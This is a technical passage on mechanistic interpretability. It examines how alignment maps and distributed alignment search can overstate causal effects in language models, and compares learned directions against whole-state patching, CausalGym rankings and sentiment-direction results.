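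This result, which is in an appendix, considerably weakens the main finding. Random networks pass when tested on new sentences, but at least one fails when tested on new names, so passing can depend on how the test inputs resemble the training inputs. For another task, the experimenter would have to work out which features of the inputs a lookup table could rely on, and change those in the test.

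### The dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another form, which is one possible reason why searches for a carry have failed. But if they allow every map, they will find whatever algorithm they look for. There is no principled way to decide how much complexity between these extremes to accept for a gain in IIA, a problem known as the non-linear representation dilemma.

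Probing research had the same problem, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. Researchers proposed plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the probe could be, but never agreed on a solution. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends choosing the kind of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features.

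### Linear maps are not safe either

In 2026, Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of their example of gender controlling a verb, in which a linear map joins two unrelated directions. The theorem applies when one direction cleanly separates two classes of input and another controls the output. If the classes are compact enough, an invertible linear map can turn the difference between them onto the controlling direction and stretch it until the output changes. A similar theorem holds for rotations, but under stricter conditions because rotations can't stretch anything. Some researchers already use invertible linear maps, including Grant and colleagues, who trained them in some of their experiments on unnatural states.

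Rotations do not find a carry variable for two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B. But when Sutter and colleagues made the map slightly more flexible, by letting it apply any invertible linear function to two of the rotated coordinates, the swaps worked well. This result could mislead someone into concluding that the carry variable had been there all along.

They moved states to points all over the plane of those two coordinates and recorded the output at each. With a genuine variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, inputs already lie in the region that produces their own output. With the carry, however, all the inputs lay in a region where the sum did not change. Inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but raising or lowering the sum by 10 required moving states along the other.

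Deleting both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at 99.12% on average. That suggests the model hardly relies on them, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Stronger evidence is that the same kind of map could make the carry change the sum by amounts other than 10. No method of addition uses a carry this way, so the map must have supplied the connection.

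### Many explanations of one small network

Restricting the map further, to groups of individual neurons, does not guarantee a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. The task was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many formulas compute it, for example:

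(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

There are 56 algorithms for computing XOR up to the depth one study considered. The study tested only two of them on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. It also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting their neurons as logic gates. There were 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

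The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Under 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

These counts overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network that computes a value in one layer and passes it to the next holds it in both. XOR is also an unusually weak test because it has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and therefore only 16 pairs of base and source. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, which is mildly encouraging for language models. Still, two different algorithms did fit one network perfectly.

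*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a given network and a given high-level model is not unique, so choosing an algorithm still leaves a choice of map.

Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different quantities but predict the same results. Having several explanations of a network may likewise be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict and control it, but it should concern anyone who wants to know which steps the network takes.

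### A philosophical defence

Philosophers discussed this problem long before it came up for neural networks. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if implementation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure between the system's parts. The new theorem shows that this requirement is still too weak when the mapping is unrestricted.

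In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard largely accept that result. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because such a map tells an experimenter how to change the network's state so that its output follows the algorithm. But they deny that all such implementations are explanatory.

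On their view, a good explanation has to predict what a system will do in cases nobody has tried. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child checks each pair separately, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces, whereas a lookup table of shapes and faces has no entry for arrows. The test with new names follows the same reasoning, and it did separate the trained model from the untrained one.

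Geiger, Harding and Icard defend linear maps on similar grounds. They argue that later layers can easily read linear information, so a linear variable is more likely to be one the network uses. They knew of no case in which a pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. They also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. But they expect that curved representations may require other maps, and that the right restriction will vary between systems.

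They are less definite about which interventions count as evidence. They describe a circuit for the equality task in which one component checks whether the first two objects match, and another computes the final answer from all four objects. Nothing in the circuit compares the last two objects separately, but a suitable change of variables turns it into the two-relation algorithm. With this mapping, changing the first relation requires the experimenter to fix the first component's value and also rewire the second component so that it ignores the first two objects.

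Most people would say that this circuit solves the task in a different way. Geiger, Harding and Icard find that intuition appealing, but they treat it as a judgement about which explanations are good and do not rule such interventions out.

Requiring the inserted values to come from real inputs would not rule out lookup tables either, since every coordinate inserted in the proof already comes from one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) requires each concept to have its own block of learned coordinates, and interventions on the block to match interventions on the concept. The lookup table also meets that requirement, because every variable has its own coordinate, so further conditions are needed.

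The defence is persuasive about what a good explanation needs. But if every network implements every algorithm that solves its task, then finding that a network implements a particular one is no longer a discovery, and all the evidence has to come from generalisation. The defence also understates the threat with the claim that even reversible neural networks could not learn the required maps. That was true for the first-object algorithm, but these networks learned the maps for the equality relations and the order of names well.

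### Compared with steering

Additive steering avoids lookup tables. In a model with 4,096-dimensional states, a difference of means consists of 4,096 numbers that are the same for every prompt, so it cannot hold a separate answer for each pair of inputs. If adding it makes replies to new prompts more polite, that must be largely because of how the model responds to it.

Steering has that advantage because it supports a weaker claim. Successful steering shows that some activations produce the desired output, which the theorem already assumes by requiring answers to be reachable, and that the same shift leads to such activations from many starting points. It doesn't test a hypothesis about the intermediate steps of an algorithm.

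Steering vectors are not unique either, since different directions can produce much the same behaviour. Alignment maps may support conflicting accounts of the computation itself, while steering vectors leave open which direction, if any, the model uses. Sutter and colleagues suspect that steering could also produce spurious connections. If a probe for one feature happens to find a direction that controls something unrelated, steering along it would make the two look connected.

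### Which control answers which objection

An alignment with high IIA is open to several objections, and no single control answers them all.

| Objection | Control that addresses it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The map does the computing | Repeat the search on an untrained network | Spurious links that exist only after training |
| The map could produce any result | Train it on arbitrary labels, or on an effect the variable should not have | Whether another sensible algorithm fits equally well |
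| The map is a lookup table | Allow only rotations or other linear maps | Spurious linear links, and variables stored in curved form |
| The map has memorised its inputs | Test on new names or objects | Shortcuts that also work for the new ones |

An untrained network is a useful baseline, but subtracting its score from the trained network's could mislead. For the 31M and 70M Pythia models, the difference would be negative because the untrained versions scored higher, but this would not mean that training had removed an algorithm.

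The control with arbitrary labels comes from probing. John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words random labels and checked whether a probe could learn those too. If it could, its success on real labels was less impressive. Other researchers have since applied the idea to causal abstraction. Making a carry change the sum by some amount other than 10 is a similar control. It is arguably a better one, because a linear map that cannot memorise random labels may still connect two real directions.

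None of these controls would have decided between the two XOR algorithms. Researchers can normally separate rival algorithms by finding swaps for which they predict different outputs, but a network with four possible inputs allows few swaps. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and give a causal reason for ignoring them.

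## A learned direction that changes the answer more than the whole state does

Controls with untrained networks and arbitrary labels help show whether a search could have succeeded with no real variable to find, but not how much of a learned direction's effect, at one layer and one token, comes from the network itself. That is hard to judge because copying a single learned direction from the source run into the base run often changes the answer more than copying the entire state, although the entire state includes that direction.

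Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with a film review. The base input to Qwen2.5-0.5B is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source input replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words. They measure the log odds of "terrible" over "great". Copying the last token's whole state after the final layer from the source run into the base run changes the log odds exactly as much as replacing the words in the review does, because the model computes its next word from that state alone. Copying only the component along the direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) changes them about three times as much.

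The learned direction changes the answer more than the whole state does, but this larger effect doesn't make it better evidence for a sentiment variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the difference to the loss function used to train the direction.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Write Δ for the difference between the two states, h_s − h_b, and w for the gradient, which lists how fast the log odds change with each coordinate of the state. For small changes the network responds roughly linearly, so to first order

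effect of copying the whole state = w·Δ

effect of copying along d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

where d has length one. The factor d·Δ is how far the edit moves the state along d, and w·d is how strongly the answer responds. If an experimenter splits the state into perpendicular directions and copies each one separately, the effects add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions together move the answer back.

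Suppose a state has two coordinates, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Only the first coordinate differs between the inputs, but the answer depends equally on both coordinates.

| Part copied from the source | Change to the base state | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of the difference, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction 22.5° from it, towards the gradient | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
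| Direction perpendicular to that one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Direction of the gradient, 45° from the difference | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The best single direction lies halfway between the difference and the gradient. Copying along it raises the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same in both inputs, and this increase produces the extra effect. Copying along the perpendicular direction lowers the second coordinate by the same amount. The two changes cancel when the whole state is copied, so the perpendicular direction's negative effect is not a rival signal in the network that the best direction leaves out. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect and copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, which is the dormant-direction illusion.

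If θ is the angle between the difference and the gradient, the largest effect of a single direction is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole state. At 45° this is 1.207. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle at the last state was 79.7°, for which the formula gives 3.3. Tanyel and Ayvaz could measure the angle before training any direction, and it predicted the largest achievable effect with a median error of 2% to 6%, depending on the model.

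The formula assumes that all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction or one direction of change. When they don't, copying along a single direction may have less effect than copying the whole state. Suppose one pair differs only in coordinate 1 and its answer responds only to that coordinate, while another pair differs only in coordinate 2 and its answer responds only to coordinate 2. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but copying along any single direction has an average effect of at most ½. This happened in the name-prediction task when Tanyel and Ayvaz used twenty different names. DAS with one direction had only about a fifth of the whole-state effect, but with 16 or more directions it exceeded the whole-state effect again.

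### What the loss function rewards

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the edited model gives to the source's answer. This loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1. The unedited model may give that answer a probability of only 60% on the source input, so strengthening the edit can still lower the loss after the edit has reproduced the source input's full effect.

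A squared-error loss can instead penalise effects that are either smaller or larger than a chosen target. Bao and colleagues (2026) proposed a third option, a distribution-matching variant of DAS for steering. It trains the edited model to reproduce the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. They wanted to avoid the overfitting that they attribute to losses that maximise the probability of one answer.

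Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these losses on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered grammar, sentiment, facts and the name-prediction task. For each loss, they trained directions from the same three random starting points and measured each direction's effect on test pairs. In 1,124 of the 1,168 usable combinations of model and task, at least one direction had a larger effect at the last state than the whole state did.

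When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the whole-state effect in 1,096 of those 1,124 cases. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. When trained with a squared error that targeted the whole-state effect, DAS had a median distance of 3.0% from that target. With the distribution-matching loss, the median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times the whole-state effect, though individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95. The starting points were the same, so the choice of loss accounts for most of the excess.

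The exceptions also fit this explanation. In 27 of the 28 cases where the direction trained with cross-entropy did not change the answer more than the whole state did, the base answer was always "ever", and the models gave it a median probability of only 0.3% to 0.6%. Much of the largest possible effect came from making "ever" even less likely, but lowering a probability that is already so small barely reduces the cross-entropy loss.

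DAS still changed the answer more than the whole state did when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the subject–verb agreement tasks with pairs of subjects that differ only in number, such as "senators" and "senator". In the original tasks, the subjects could be "senators" and "minister", which differ in more than number. DAS exceeded the whole state in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. Changing only the noun and keeping its number did not change the answer on average. These results are evidence against the explanation that the whole-state effect is too small because the source and base inputs differ in a second feature with an opposing effect.

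### Held-out data does not remove the excess

Testing on new inputs removes effects that depend on particular training examples, but an exaggerated push towards the answer may work equally well on every example. On new prompts about cities and other entities, the direction DAS learned changed the answer more than the whole state did in 223 of the 224 cases where a direction could do so.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested a larger change in the inputs. They built sentences for several grammatical constructions and made a second test set from an entirely separate vocabulary. In one construction, "The man knows who the teacher liked" should end there, while "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs an object such as "her". DAS results fluctuated considerably on the new vocabulary. Copying the complete outputs of individual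 components, which requires no training, gave consistent results on both vocabularies. In Pythia 1B, this method identified the same few attention heads across seven related constructions.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested cross-entropy DAS on that second set, its median effect fell to 0.45 times the whole-state effect. A direction can therefore be too strong on inputs like its training data and too weak on others. Testing on held-out vocabulary reveals when a direction is too weak, but detecting that it is too strong requires comparing its effect with that of the whole state.

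### Inside the network

The whole-state effect always equals T, the full effect of changing the input, when an experimenter copies the last state or the states at every position of one layer. The state at a single token in a middle layer usually carries only part of the difference between the inputs, so the experimenter has to measure its whole-state effect, G.

Tanyel and Ayvaz did this in the six smallest models, at every second layer and at the last token of each part of the sentence. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

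A site may matter only together with another one, so they also measured how much patching the whole state added when they patched a second part of the sentence in the same layer. They called the larger of this effect and the effect of patching the site alone G*. The DAS effect still exceeded G* at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 of these, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, with or without the second part. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but a tenth were above 0.43 T.

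Much of the excess comes from attention. A head at the last token weights an earlier token by how well that token's state matches the head's query. If the two inputs differ in a direction that doesn't affect this match, copying the whole state leaves the head's attention unchanged, to first order. A learned direction can combine the part that differs with the part that affects the match, and so increase the head's attention to a token that would otherwise get little.

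To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the edits with all later attention weights fixed at their values in the base run. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect, but the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching fell by 58%. For example, at layer 10 on the verb "cherished" in the film review, whole-state patching moved the answer by 0.09 T and DAS moved it by 0.86 T. With attention fixed, DAS moved it by 0.09 T.

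The effect at the verb was also lopsided. In one trained run, the direction increased attention to the verb when the source review was negative, but when the source was positive it reduced that attention and moved the answer by only 0.03 T. An interchange of a sentiment variable should work about equally well in both cases.

With the squared-error loss, whether a learned direction overshoots at these sites depends on the target. When the target was T, the direction still exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 T, nearly as much as with cross-entropy (0.11 T), because it was trained to produce the full effect at a site that carries only part of it. When the target was G, the direction's effect came close to G. This is expected of a loss that rewards hitting G, but it confirms that nothing in the network forces a learned direction to overshoot. The distribution-matching variant has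 the same problem as squared error with target T, because it is trained to match the complete output of the source run. It too moved the answer at most of the sites where whole-state patching had no positive effect.

### Difference of means, copied and added

A difference of means, from which steering vectors are usually built, showed no such excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used it as the direction of an interchange, its effect stayed close to G and, across all the sites, was 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching. (They left out the name-prediction task, where the two classes of input don't determine the answer.) The average gradient gave 0.93 times the total. But the direction halfway between these two, which also requires no training, gave 2.11 times. The excess therefore depends on which direction the experimenter copies, and training with cross-entropy is one way to find directions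 that produce it.

As the two-coordinate example shows, if the states in every pair differ along the same line, the difference of means points along that line. Copying the component along it then transfers the entire difference between the states, so the interchange is the same edit as whole-state patching and changes the answer by the same amount.

This is reassuring about the vector, but much less so about steering with it, because in steering the experimenter sets the strength. In the example, adding (3, 0) to the base state moves the answer by 3, three times the whole-state effect, even though the direction is sound. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only interchanges and say that their figures don't apply to steering.

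### The CausalGym ranking

The results of *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), an influential comparison of methods for finding a direction, look different when whole-state patching is the reference. The paper tested the methods on 29 grammar tasks in Pythia models of nine sizes. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method supplied one direction for the interchanges. The score was the logarithm of the factor by which an interchange multiplied the odds of the source's answer over the base's. Arora and colleagues took the highest score from any part of the sentence at each layer, then averaged these scores over layers.

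As a control, they repeated the test with the arbitrary answers "dog" and "give". A method's selectivity is the difference between its scores with the real answers and with the arbitrary ones. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the score of whole-state patching for reference.

| How the method chooses the direction | Score | Selectivity | Median ratio to whole-state score |
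|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 2.38 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| k-means clustering | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.48 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 | 0.46 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Selectivity can be higher than the score because swaps sometimes make the arbitrary answer less likely. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the classifier direction Σ⁻¹Δμ, hardly affected the answer.

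Arora and colleagues concluded that DAS finds the directions with the largest causal effect, but they inferred from its selectivity that much of its advantage came from having access to the model's outputs during training. Their appendix includes scores for whole-state patching, which they describe as a far more expressive intervention than any of the methods they compared. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, and the median ratio of DAS's score to whole-state patching's was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each size. The other methods, including the random baseline, scored higher than whole-state patching in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons, mostly by small margins.

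A programming error also caused some of the gap between DAS and the simpler methods. The released code mixed up the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected the 19 tasks where these positions can differ. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error and reran the tasks in the five smallest models. The difference-of-means score rose from 0.58–0.78 times the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98 times. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching.

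So the ranking is a good guide to which method can change the answer most, but not to which best locates what the model uses. The benchmark's account of how information moves is better supported. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" permits a continuation with "any". Arora and colleagues used DAS to trace this information from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. In Pythia-1b, whole-state patching has its largest effects at the same words in the same order. But from layer 6 on, DAS still reports effects above T at "No", while whole-state patching has an effect of at most 0.06 T there. DAS alone would therefore suggest that the model still relies on that word's state in those layers.

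### The 109.8% sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a single direction that distinguishes positive from negative text. They tested each candidate by swapping the model's activation along that direction between film reviews in Pythia-1.4b, then measuring how much of the gap between the two reviews' outputs the swap closed. The direction found by difference of means closed 73.9% of the gap, and the one found by DAS closed 109.8%. Swapping along the DAS direction also reversed 100% of the model's answers, compared with 82% for difference of means.

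According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, the published code patches the direction at every position of a layer, where copying the whole states would score exactly 100%. The learned direction appears to score nearly ten points above the maximum the network itself can produce.

In this case, however, the excess may be chance. Each model had only 22 to 28 test prompts, so the results are imprecise. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code on Pythia-1.4b and got a score of 114.7%, with a 95% range of 85% to 137%. The ranges for six of seven models included 100%, and the seventh was below it. One model scored 198.8%, but its range extended down to 91.9%. The code also trained the direction by patching only the adjective, so the loss never favored an excess at the full set of positions. The 109.8% figure is equally weak evidence for inflation and for one direction outperforming the whole state.

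The case for a sentiment direction doesn't depend on that figure. Tigges and colleagues trained the direction on artificial reviews and then tested it on phrases from real ones, where DAS closed 47% of the gap and the difference of means closed 27.5%. Both are far below 100%, so the higher DAS score here may reflect a better direction. Deleting the sentiment direction also removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy in classifying real reviews. When they added increasing multiples of the direction to the first layer, the model's continuation of a glowing review became steadily more negative. They were wary of steering on its own because it pushes activations outside their normal range, but they trusted this result partly because the swaps had already worked.

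### Three steps for reporting a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a routine comparison for any learned direction:

1. Measure G*, the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give its margin of error.
2. Report the learned effect divided by G*. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
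3. If G* is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the edit with attention fixed. The whole procedure needs at most five edited runs per test pair at each site and no further training. Applied to DAS in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gives these results, in multiples of T:

| Site | Learned effect | G* | Learned effect, attention fixed |
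|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last token, final state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.006 |

The first two rows raise no concern. The third and fourth have large excesses, but only the one at "cherished" comes from attention. The last word's final state has no attention after it, so its excess comes directly from mixing the difference and the gradient.

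Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would hide part of this excess. Once whole-state patching gets every test pair right, a learned direction gets the same perfect score even if its effect is three times as large. IIA hid the excess in this way in 317 of the 1,103 cases in which DAS exceeded the whole-state effect at the last state. The excess was easier to see inside the networks, where DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching at more than half of the sites with a larger DAS effect.

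### What the yardstick can't measure

Whole-state patching measures how much a site contributes to the difference between two answers, but it doesn't identify which variable the site carries. A direction with the same effect as the whole state may therefore still be the wrong one. In the two-coordinate example, the difference and gradient directions both have an effect of exactly 1, although half the movement along the gradient is in a coordinate that never varies. The spurious direction in the earlier three-number network also matched the whole state's effect exactly. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted for the name-prediction task had a larger effect than the whole state, but their other evidence for it still stands. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures only the size of an effect.

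The third step can also lead us to dismiss a real variable. Suppose two inputs differ by Δ = (1, −1) and the gradient is (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate has an effect of 1, copying the second has an effect of −1, and copying both has no effect. The network uses both coordinates, and each varies naturally, but their effects cancel here. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. That is a good reply if we want to know what the site contributes to the output, but not if we want to know which variables it holds.

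Cancellation is still an unlikely explanation for most of their 4,300 sites. The upper limit on G* at these sites had a median of 0.001 T, so the opposing effects would have had to balance almost perfectly at many sites. Cancellation remains possible at some sites, including 1,147 where G* was significantly negative.

A near-zero result may also mean that the information is spread out. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied only the last token of each part of the sentence and combined at most two parts, so they would miss information that the network carries in three places at once. Whole-state patching can also produce artificial effects when it covers only some positions. Copying the states of the adjective and the verb in Pythia-410m moved the answer by up to 122% of T, because the run combined states from two different reviews.

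Whole-state patching is least useful as a reference where several concepts share a site. It must fail a test such as RAVEL or MIB, because it changes a city's other attributes along with its country, so a learned subspace that beats it there may have done what the experimenter wanted. More generally, T is the effect of moving to the source's own answer. In the adding example, the source's answer was 15 and the algorithm predicted 14, so copying a state that already contains the whole answer would be the wrong standard for a subspace that should carry only the sum.

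The comparison works again if the pairs differ in a single concept, as "senators" and "senator" differ only in number. Such pairs are easy to write for grammar but much harder to find for facts. Madrid and Mexico City share a language, but they differ in continent and time zone as well as country.
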